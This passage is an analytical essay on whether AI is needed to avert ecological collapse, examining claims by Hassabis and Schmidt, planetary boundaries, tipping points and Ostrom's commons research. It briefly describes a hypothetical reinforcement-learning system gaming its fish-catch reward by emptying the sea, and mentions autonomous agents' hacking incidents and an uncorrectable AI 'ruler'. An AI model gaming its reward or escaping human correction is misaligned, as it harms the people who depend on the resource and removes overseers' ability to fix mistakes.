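# Whether humanity needs AI to manage planetary systems and avert ecological collapse

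## The claim that civilisation needs AI

Some scientists and technology executives believe that people are managing the planet badly and that only advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can fix this in time. Their claim is about planetary systems, which are natural or human systems whose failure would affect the whole world, such as the climate, the oceans, the food supply or the nuclear arsenals. Much of the argument is about ecological collapse, a large and lasting loss of the ecosystem functions that people depend on. Such a collapse would be a disaster, but it is not the same as human extinction.

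Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has made one of the plainest statements of the claim. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him to describe the best that AI could bring. Hassabis gave climate as an example. He saw no way to solve it except through more technology, including new kinds of energy that AI would help to develop, because he did not think the world would "get collective action together quick enough". Climate is a standard collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Speaking of society's pressing problems in general, Hassabis said "I think we need the cavalry today" and that he would be very worried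 if he did not know that AI was on its way.

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, had been blunter in October 2024. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, an interviewer at a think-tank event asked him whether the industry could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with climate goals. Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway, since "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". By "the problem" he may have meant climate change, or only AI's electricity use, which the interviewer had asked about. Elsayed-Ali (2025) took the broader reading and likened the remark to a September 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had listed "fixing the climate" among future triumphs.

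All three men have money or careers in AI. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). According to Business Insider, Schmidt had founded White Stork, a maker of AI-powered drones, two years before his remark. *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, a critical piece in the newsletter Disconnect, adds that he funds the think tank that hosted him. He has since co-founded Bolt, which develops data-centre campuses in West Texas. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reports that Bolt hopes to reach ten gigawatts, starting with natural gas and adding wind, solar and nuclear power later. These interests don't make the claim false, but they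 do make the men's confidence poor evidence for it, so the claim has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

### Three meanings of "need"

People use "need" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI does some job better or more cheaply than people did before. A stronger claim is that collapse is less likely with AI than without it. The strongest is that people cannot avert collapse without AI.

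Advanced AI could make civilisation safer without being necessary for its survival. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of collapse this century is 20 per cent without advanced AI and 15 per cent with it. AI would then reduce the risk, but civilisation would still have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century without it.

The three claims also need different evidence. A single good forecasting system is enough to show that AI is useful. Showing that AI makes collapse less likely requires comparing a future with AI to one without it, including any dangers AI adds, because a technology can be useful in many places and still raise the odds of disaster. Showing that collapse is unavoidable without AI requires ruling out every other way of averting it, including institutions that nobody has tried yet.

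Hassabis moves between these claims. His remark about climate in TIME comes close to the strongest one, although he called technology in general indispensable, with AI as only a part of it. He was milder in Dublin in October 2026, where, according to ECO's *Hassabis defende que criatividade humana continua essencial na era da IA* (2026), he said that AI will be part of the solution and not only part of the problem. Someone could accept that and still think the world would manage without AI. Schmidt spoke of a bet, which requires only better odds, so his remark fits the middle claim.

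### Four degrees of delegation

It also matters how much control people would hand over to AI. One example is the annual fishing quota for a sea, which ministers from the coastal states meet every year to agree on.

If ministers setting a cod quota use AI as a tool, it supplies information or inventions, such as an estimate from survey catches and water temperatures that the sea holds 500,000 tonnes of cod. The ministers decide what to do with the estimate. As an adviser, AI recommends a quota of 80,000 tonnes, but the ministers may still settle on 110,000 because the fleets at home are angry. As a controller, AI decides within limits that people can change. The ministers require a quota between 60,000 and 100,000 tonnes, the AI picks the figure, and the boats must keep to it. If the ministers dislike the results, they can change the limits or switch the system off. As a ruler, AI decides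 and no minister, judge or voter can overrule it.

Each minister has a reason to want a larger share than the sea can sustain. Better estimates and recommendations don't change that. A controller takes the yearly decision away from the ministers, but they face the same temptation whenever they revise the limits. Only a ruler removes the temptation permanently, and it also removes every means of correcting a mistake. If the AI misjudges the cod or has the wrong goal, the fishing towns have to live with the result. So the degree of delegation that would do most to address failures of cooperation also depends most on the AI being right.

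The boundaries between forecasting, advising and controlling can blur in practice. If ministers never dare to contradict an AI adviser, it is in effect in control. Still, evidence about how an AI performs in one role does not carry over to the next. An excellent record in forecasting cod stocks gives almost no reason to let the same system govern the sea.

Business Standard's *AGI among most momentous periods, requires navigation* (2026) quotes Hassabis calling AI the "ultimate tool" for scientific discovery, and in TIME he named staying in charge of AI systems as one of the two hard problems ahead. Schmidt also treats AI as a tool, hoping it will help to develop more efficient sources of energy, as Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* describes. Neither man proposed that AI should govern anything. That idea appears in the work of writers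 such as the scientist James Lovelock, whose book *Novacene* imagined machines that keep the Earth cool for their own sake.

### What AI systems are, and how far they have come

Most of the AI systems now in the news are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then answer, reason and act through language. Some work as agents, carrying out a chain of steps on a computer with little supervision. AlphaFold is a specialised system built for one scientific task.

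Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most of a defined reward. For example, a system might practise on a simulated sea and earn a point for every tonne of cod landed over fifty years. If the training works, it will learn to leave enough cod to breed, but will probably empty the sea in the fiftieth year because later fish earn no points. If it earns points only for this year's catch, it will learn to empty the sea at once. Both are failures of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims that the people responsible for it intend, rather than software malfunctions. The ministers wanted fish to remain after the period being scored, but the reward did not account for that.

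These systems have uneven abilities. A Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet in February 2026 Hassabis said that such models still make mistakes on elementary sums. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he also described them that day as "kind of frozen" when they reach the public, because they do not go on learning from experience after training. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he also listed better memory and long-term planning as missing. These gaps would matter in a system that had to manage a sea for decades.

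Progress since then has been quick. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* mentions the claim and a run of recent hacking incidents by autonomous agents. According to ECO, Hassabis called those incidents early warning signs. He thought they had done little harm only because the systems are not yet very powerful, and that this could change as soon as next year.

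Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go beyond today's systems. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and his forecasts for its arrival have shortened. In February 2026, Observer reported that he expected it in five to eight years, although Business Standard quoted him at the same summit as saying "maybe within the next five years". After changing jobs in August, he told Mint in *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* that he expected it in two to three years. Superintelligence would go further still, far exceeding the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has shown such a system, and much of the argument about rescue concerns what one might do.

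### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case for handing planetary systems to AI has four premises.

1. Under present management, collapse is likely.
2. Human institutions, even reformed, will not prevent it in time without AI.
3. AI could prevent it in time.
4. Handing over would not bring an equal or greater danger.

If collapse is likely and human institutions cannot stop it by themselves, civilisation needs AI in the strongest sense. But AI might not be able to stop it either, so the argument needs a third premise, that AI can. The fourth premise is that using AI this way would not do more harm than the collapse it prevents, and this has to hold before anyone should act on the other three. A person who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only a 24 per cent chance of being true.

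The second premise includes the words "even reformed", so a long list of failed treaties is not enough to support it, because the list shows only that present institutions are failing. A passage in the New Statesman makes the stronger argument that society's hardest problems lie beyond human reach because the brain can store only so much, lives are short, and large organisations turn sluggish. No reform removes those limits, but they apply just as much to the people who would have to build and supervise the AI.

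Hassabis relies on all four premises, though he states the last as a condition, saying AI will help "if we build AI correctly". On the climate, Altman claims only that AI can fix it. Schmidt needs the second and third premises. He spoke of missing climate goals, which is not yet collapse, and said little about the danger of AI beyond admitting that people may make mistakes in using it. His reasoning also has a gap, because even if the world will miss its climate goals, it can miss them narrowly or badly, and emissions that widen the miss do further harm.

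Schmidt's critics mainly attacked the third premise. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, saw nothing close to a tight argument that AI would make up for its environmental damage. He wanted independent scientists to estimate the odds and society to have a vote. He also thought Schmidt had conflated the language models that consume the power with the specialised systems that might help the climate. Part of this criticism is dated, because Marcus wrote before GPT-5, when language models stumbled over river-crossing puzzles, and they now do serious mathematics. His question about the odds is still fair. A reader commenting beneath his essay may have raised a stronger objection, that people already know what to do but are unwilling to do it, in which case a more inventive AI would not obviously help.

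The best part of Hassabis's case is his answer to the collective action problem. If AI helped to deliver fusion power, much better batteries and new superconductors, energy would be clean and cost almost nothing, he told Perrigo, and there would be much less reason for conflict over scarce resources. A country would give up coal because the alternative was cheaper, so no treaty or cooperation would be needed.

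AI can shorten the search for a better battery, but testing the battery and building a factory to make it still take time and money. Hassabis said in Dublin that many green technologies already work but remain at the laboratory stage, and need investment to scale up production and bring down the price. According to Cybernews, he also said there that AI's hypotheses in fields such as chemistry and biology still need to be checked by experiment.

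His views on the fourth premise are in tension with his views on the second. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. "Just look at climate," he said. In a July 2026 post reported in Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he was confident that people can handle the technical risks of AI, but only if they give themselves time, which he said neither the industry nor society was doing. If nations cooperate too poorly to deal with the climate, we need some reason to expect them to cooperate well enough to build a safe AI.

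One possible reason is that fewer parties are involved. Everybody burns fuel, whereas only a few giant companies own the computing power that AGI will require, as Perrigo points out, and a few companies may be easier to persuade to agree than two hundred states. There is reason to doubt even this, because Hassabis told Perrigo that open models, which anyone in the world can use for any purpose, are already "pretty good".

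## What ecological collapse means and how likely it is

The first premise is that collapse is likely under present management. Whether that is true depends on what collapses, because people use similar language about five very different events:

- People cross a planetary boundary when one kind of human pressure on the Earth passes an estimated limit, beyond which the risk of harmful change rises.
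- A system passes a tipping point when it begins to change by its own feedbacks and becomes hard to return.
- An ecosystem collapses when it loses the species or functions that made it what it was, as when algae take over a dead coral reef.
- A society collapses, in the definition that Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave in *Climate Endgame*, when it fragments politically or its state fails, with a fairly quick and lasting loss of capital and identity. Many people may die.
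- Extinction means that no humans are left.

The Aral Sea in Central Asia is a good example of how far apart these can be. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted its rivers to water cotton. The sea shrank and turned salty, and by the early 1980s commercial fishing there had ended. The fishing towns suffered badly, but the society around them carried on. (The Soviet Union did break up ten years later, though for other reasons.)

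Writers often treat evidence for one of these events as evidence for another. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, a 2025 review, introduces planetary boundaries as an accepted way of thinking about existential risks. Yet humanity has already crossed most of these boundaries, and its population is larger and richer than when it crossed the first.

### How scientists set a planetary boundary

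Rockström and colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries in 2009 in *A safe operating space for humanity*. They identified nine natural processes that keep the Earth in the state it has had during the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of steady climate in which people took up farming and built cities. For each process, they looked for something measurable and tried to estimate how far people could push it before the risk of serious change began to rise.

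Before the Industrial Revolution, the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. The group set the boundary at 350 ppm, partly to protect the polar ice sheets. Records of the ancient climate suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100 ppm. The danger level for the ice therefore lies between 350 and 550 ppm, and the group chose the bottom of that range. They also worried that standard climate models left out slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice cover. With those included, doubling carbon dioxide might eventually warm the planet by 6°C rather than 3°C.

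The carbon dioxide concentration was 387 ppm when they wrote. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) put it at 423 ppm, and *A Living Planet* (Globaïa, 2026), a visual companion to the 2026 assessment, shows 426 ppm.

A less cautious group could have chosen 450 ppm from the same evidence, which is where Sakschewski and colleagues now place the start of the high-risk zone. Rockström's group acknowledged that a "safe" distance from a threshold depends on how societies choose to deal with risk. *Sounding the Alarm*, a review of global health risks, points out that nobody knows the size of the safety margin. Carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s and the ice sheets are still there, so crossing a boundary doesn't necessarily cause immediate collapse. That is weak reassurance, because ice sheets take centuries or millennia to respond.

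The table gives one measure for each of the nine processes, with the values from the 2025 assessment. Some processes have a second measure.

| Process | Measure | Boundary | 2025 value | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 423 ppm | Yes |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100–1,000 | Yes |
| Land system change | Share of original forest still standing | 75% | 59% | Yes |
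| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 22.6% | Yes |
| Nutrient (biogeochemical) flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming per year | 62 million tonnes | 165 million tonnes | Yes |
| Novel entities (plastics, synthetic chemicals) | Share released without adequate safety tests | 0% | Above 0% | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (falls as the sea turns more acidic) | 2.86 | 2.84 | Yes |
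| Aerosols (airborne particles) | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 | No |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 285.7 | No |

The Planetary Health Check (2026), released in September, again counts seven of the nine planetary boundaries as crossed. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities as the four in the high-risk zone. Only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

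Researchers counted three crossed planetary boundaries in 2009 and four in 2015, and Richardson, Steffen and colleagues counted six in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023). Part of this rise is real damage and part comes from changes in measurement. In 2009 Rockström's group had no figure for chemical pollution and thought freshwater use was still within its limit. Researchers later set a boundary for pollution and changed what they measured for freshwater, and both now count as crossed. By contrast, they loosened the nitrogen limit from about 35 million tonnes a year to 62 million, on a slightly different measure. Ocean acidification, the newest crossing, is less than 1 per cent past its limit.

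The boundary for species loss has drawn the most criticism. Rockström's group set it at ten times the natural rate of extinction and called this "only a very preliminary estimate". Legal Planet's *How useful are planetary boundaries* (2009) compared the figure to a shot in the dark and objected that readers would adopt the numbers and ignore the uncertainty. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm argued that nobody had found a global level of species loss at which ecosystems collapse. They also argued that the framework's terms were too vague to test, and that a supposedly safe limit encourages governments to keep destroying nature until they reach it.

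Rockström, Richardson and colleagues replied the same year, in *Planetary Boundaries: Separating Fact from Fiction*, that the framework does not assume a global tipping point for every process, and that a boundary is a warning of rising risk, not a licence to destroy. The record supports the first point. The 2009 paper had already said that some processes have no known threshold, and slides published by British Pugwash (2011) divide the nine processes by whether they have one. But if there is no threshold to avoid, we need some other reason to draw the line at ten times the natural rate rather than at five or fifty, and the framework has never had a very good one. The boundaries are useful as a list of pressures that are high and mostly rising, but we can't use them to judge how close anything is to collapse.

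### Tipping points

The Greenland ice sheet is up to three kilometres thick, so its surface is high in cold air. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past a certain temperature, this feedback would keep the ice shrinking even if the warming stopped. Reversing the process is harder than starting it. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the ice does not regain its present shape even if temperatures return to today's level.

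Armstrong McKay and colleagues collected the evidence on such thresholds in *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (2022). Five of their estimates, with warming measured from pre-industrial times, are:

| System | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | About 10 years |
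| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | About 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | About 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat towards Europe | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | About 50 years |

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, which is already inside the ranges for the reefs and both ice sheets. The timescales in the last column matter as much as the other columns. A generation alive today might commit the world to losing Greenland's ice, which would raise sea levels by seven metres. People would have many centuries to move their cities, but much less time to adapt to the loss of the reefs.

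The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by Lenton and some 160 other scientists, lowered the best estimate of the tipping point for reefs to 1.2°C of warming and concluded that they are already passing it. Recent heat makes this plausible. According to We Don't Have Time, heat strong enough to cause bleaching reached about 84 per cent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025. Bleached coral has lost the algae that feed it but can recover if the water cools soon enough, so the figure doesn't measure how much reef has died. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs are declining but pointed to signs that some corals can adapt, and thought some reefs could survive even 2°C. Still, reefs are the strongest case of an ecosystem collapsing worldwide, and hundreds of millions of people depend on them for food or income.

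It is much less clear that the living world as a whole could tip. In *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?* (2013), Brook, Ellis and colleagues argued that the whole land biosphere could tip together only if the same pressure hit ecosystems everywhere and got the same response, or if ecosystems were so closely connected that a collapse in one spread to the next. They found that neither condition holds. Oceans separate the continents, and a savannah in Kenya and a forest in Finland respond differently to warming. On this view, global damage is the sum of many local losses, some abrupt and some slow, with no single point of no return.

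In *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* (2013), Lenton and Williams largely agreed with Brook and colleagues about ecosystems but noted that the planet has tipped before, when the atmosphere, oceans and life changed together. In *Multiscale Regime Shifts and Planetary Boundaries* (2013), Hughes and colleagues argued that trade and travel are breaking down the isolation that Brook's argument relies on, but admitted that nobody understands how local shifts might add up to a global one. I think Brook and colleagues are more convincing about land ecosystems, though their argument doesn't cover ice sheets or ocean currents.

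Kemp and colleagues are more worried about chains of tipping points, in which one makes the next more likely. In their most extreme example, a simulation, low clouds over the oceans break up when carbon dioxide exceeds roughly 1,200 ppm, nearly three times today's level, adding about 8°C of warming. They describe such effects as largely speculative.

### From failed harvests to failed states

Ecological damage could hurt a society in many ways, but researchers most often discuss its effects on the food supply. Suppose heat and drought ruin the harvest in several large grain-growing regions in the same summer. Grain prices jump, and governments that fear shortages ban exports, which pushes prices up again. Poor families in importing countries can't afford bread. Some leave and others riot, and a state that was already weak loses control. Its neighbours then have to deal with refugees and perhaps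 fighting, while their own food is expensive too.

The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain, where warming reduces harvests. For the biggest maize-growing regions, Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production is 7 per cent at 2°C of warming and 86 per cent at 4°C. Such models rarely allow for farmers changing their crops or planting dates, so the second figure may be too high, but few researchers doubt that the risk rises with warming. The effect of poor harvests on prices is also well documented. In 2010 a heatwave destroyed much of Russia's wheat, the government banned exports, and world wheat prices rose steeply.

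Migration follows less reliably because moving costs money, which the poorest often lack. Most people who do move stay within their own country. The World Bank's *Groundswell* report (2021) estimated that climate change could cause up to 216 million people to move within their countries by 2050. That would strain many governments, but it is very different from mass migration across borders.

For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues asked a group of experts how much climate affects armed conflict. The experts' best estimates were that it had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk over the past century, and they ranked poverty, weak states and earlier violence as more important. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship complicated and describe climate as possibly a risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists.

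Sri Lanka went through much of this chain in 2021 and 2022, although no ecological collapse started it. The government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Harvests fell while the country was also running out of foreign currency. Food and fuel became scarce, crowds stormed the president's residence, and he fled abroad. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie use the ban as a warning against rash environmental policy. The crisis is also a useful test of the food route, because every step up to the fall of a government took place and the state survived. Sri Lanka borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and held an election.

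Foreign help of that kind would be scarce if many countries failed together, which is the main worry about the last link in the chain. Kemp and colleagues expect any breakdown to begin in one region and then spread. They compare it with the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when connections that normally spread losses thinly carried the failure from bank to bank. They also warn against drawing simple lessons from past societies that collapsed in changing climates. Those societies had no container ships or grain reserves on other continents. Nobody has observed a modern world economy failing in this way, so there is no direct evidence for that link.

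### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a single computer model, World3, to track population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metals, and the feedbacks between them. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople.

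In the standard run, industry grows by reinvesting part of its output. This uses up the richest ores and oilfields, so extracting what is left takes more of society's output and leaves less to reinvest. In the early twenty-first century, industry stops growing and begins to shrink. Farms that depend on its fertiliser and machinery then produce less food, and by about the middle of the century population is falling because more people die. Doubling the resources doesn't prevent this, because industry grows for longer and pollution then cuts the harvests. The model reaches a stable future only in runs that stop the growth of population and industry and add cleaner technology. These runs were not meant as forecasts.

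*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) found that data from 1970 to 2000 fitted the model's standard run better than its more hopeful runs. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) used newer data and found the closest fit with two other runs. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse from pollution. The other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline.

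These results fall well short of proving the model right, though admirers sometimes treat them as proof. The runs all climb in similar ways until about 2020 and only then separate, so a good match up to 2020 confirms that the world grew but doesn't test the part of the model that produces the collapse. *Models of Doom* (1973), by critics at the University of Sussex, showed that the collapse was postponed indefinitely when technology improved steadily each year in every part of the model. The result therefore depends heavily on whether human ingenuity keeps up, which the model takes as an input.

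### How likely is collapse?

The risk of ecological collapse depends heavily on how hot the world gets. Kemp and colleagues count warming of 3°C or more by 2100 as extreme, and the UN Environment Programme projects only slightly less under current policies. The climate might also react more strongly than expected. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18 per cent chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 4.5°C of warming.

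Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, thought that Kemp and colleagues were too pessimistic. Kemp and colleagues had estimated that about 2 billion people could live in extreme heat by 2070, compared with 30 million today, using a scenario in which the world still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues called that scenario implausible. In the one they considered more plausible, warming reaches 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 and costs between about 2 and 15 per cent of world output. Even under a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophes, but feared that exaggerating them makes people rash or despotic.

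Kemp and colleagues conceded in their reply to Burgess that such high emissions now look unlikely, but argued that strong feedbacks could still bring the same temperatures. They also distrusted the economic models, with some reason, since a model built on ordinary years is a poor guide to a breakdown. They split the risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They pointed out that even if each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent.

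The 99 per cent figure is invented, so the result is not an estimate. Using 99.9 per cent instead lowers the answer to 0.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause catastrophe. If all five had to go wrong, and they were independent, the same figures would give one chance in ten billion. They aren't independent, since a hotter world also weakens fragile states, so the true probability lies somewhere between those numbers, but we have no good way of saying where.

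Extinction is even less likely, because every surviving group of people would have to die out. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, suggests that better estimates of climate sensitivity have made the catastrophic scenarios less probable, but notes that scientists have not yet ruled out some extreme ones. Ecological damage might contribute more to the risk of extinction indirectly, by leaving people less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

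The first premise is well supported if "collapse" means the loss of major ecosystems, and for coral reefs it is probably coming true now. Nobody has shown that a worldwide collapse of societies is likely. Nobody has measured how often a regional breakdown would spread, how much damage to ecosystems a modern economy can absorb, or how much adaptation would help, and few have tried. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health in which only 189 discussed the more extreme outcomes in any depth.

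A defender of the premise could fairly answer that even a 5 per cent chance of losing civilisation would be far too high. I agree, but the premise would then have to be that collapse is possible rather than likely. That possibility is reason enough to cut emissions and protect forests, which are worth doing anyway, but it is a weaker reason to accept a remedy that might itself be catastrophic.

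## Why shared resources are overused, and when people prevent it

The second premise is that human institutions, even reformed, will not prevent collapse in time without AI. Institutions fail for different reasons, and AI would help with some of them much more than with others. Most failures are of five kinds:

- Missing knowledge: nobody knows how much the resource can bear. In the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated the cod off Newfoundland, so ministers set the quotas too high.
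- Missing technology: people know what is wrong but have no affordable alternative. Airlines, for example, have no cheap replacement for jet fuel.
- Conflicting incentives: the parties face a collective action problem, as they do over the climate.
- Weak enforcement: a good rule exists, but people break it because nobody catches or punishes them. Much illegal logging is like this.
- Disagreement about aims: the parties want different things. Norway hunts whales for meat and Australia wants all commercial whaling to stop, and a better count of whales wouldn't settle the quarrel.

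A single disaster can involve several of these. In 1989 the Canadian scientists corrected their estimate and advised a steep cut in the cod quota. Ministers then knew about the problem, but they still had an incentive to protect jobs in the fishing towns, so they made a much smaller cut. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery.

### The public goods game

Economists study conflicting incentives with a game. Ten players each hold 10 units of money and can put as much of it as they like into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and splits it equally among all ten, including anyone who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 100 units to 300 and each player ends with 30, compared with 10 if nobody gives.

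If nine players give everything and one gives nothing, the pot grows to 270 and each player receives 27. The defector also keeps his original 10 units, so he ends with 37. Each unit a player gives returns only 0.3 to him, while the other nine share 2.7. Giving all 10 units therefore costs him 7, whatever the others do. A lone giver among nine defectors would end with 3, and the others would have 13 each. If all ten players reason correctly about their own money, they give nothing and end with 10 each, when they could have had 30 each by giving everything.

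Playing the game repeatedly can change this. Suppose everyone gives until somebody defects, and then nobody gives again. A defector gains 7 units once and loses 20 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above 7/27, or about 26 per cent, a player can expect to do better by giving than by defecting. But if the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to give in it, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

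Players also need a way to detect and penalize defectors. A fine of more than 7 units removes the temptation to defect if the group catches every defector. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to exceed 28 units. Somebody must also pay for the inspectors, and each player would rather somebody else did, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

People do better than this reasoning predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter found that contributions fell round after round in games without fines but rose when players could pay to fine each other. Some players paid to fine strangers they would not meet again, which a purely selfish player would never do. In similar experiments with a shared resource, groups that could talk but not enforce promises still took less and earned more than groups that could not talk.

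### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps everything he earns from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each goes on adding cows until the pasture can't feed them. The pasture is a common-pool resource, which means it is hard to keep people from using it, and what one person takes leaves less for the rest. Hardin's main concern was population growth. He thought appeals to conscience would fail and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". For resources like the pasture, he saw private property or public control as the solution.

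Many scholars at the time assumed that users could not organise themselves (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who in 2009 became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics, showed that they often had. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed forests, pastures and irrigation canals for centuries. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who have no rules and never talk to each other, the users of most real commons had rules and held meetings. Hardin later conceded that he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons.

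One of her cases comes from Japan, where thousands of villages held the surrounding mountain forests and meadows in common. She drew on research by Margaret McKean, who estimated that villages managed about 12 million hectares this way between 1600 and 1867. The headman usually chose the day when people could start harvesting each plant. Winter fodder was scarce, so one adult from each household waited for the temple bell and then cut grass in a line with the neighbours. Once the grass had dried, they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Rights belonged to households rather than individuals, so a large family got no more than a small one, which addressed Hardin's worry about population.

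Most villages hired "detectives" to patrol the mountain on horseback. A first offender might settle with some cash and sake, which the detective kept. For worse offences, the village took the offender's harvest, tools and horse, and in extreme cases it banished the offender. A detective in Hirano once found thirty intruders, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles for their vegetables and believed that the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay by giving money to the school.

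McKean found no case of a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. The villages she studied were not always fair, since some gave political rights to only a few households. Ostrom chose institutions that had lasted, so her cases show that people can manage a commons well but not how often they do.

### How well the principles hold up

Ostrom found eight broad features of the successful communities, which she called design principles, but no single set of rules that all the communities shared. Cox and colleagues tested the principles on 77 cases that other researchers had described, and split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the community had the feature and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

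| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
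| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small organisations sit within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Cox and colleagues also scored 91 studies from 1 to 5 by how strongly they supported the principles, and the average was 3.73, just short of "moderately supportive". The lowest scores came from nine purely theoretical studies, so much of the criticism rested on argument rather than fieldwork. Studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well as studies designed to test them, which makes it less likely that the support came from Ostrom's admirers seeing what they hoped to find.

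These counts can't separate cause from effect. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already degraded.

Who the guards work for seems to matter a good deal. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber. The weakest result was for the principle of nesting small organisations within larger ones, and any attempt to extend village methods to the planet would depend most on that principle.

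### Why treaties stay small

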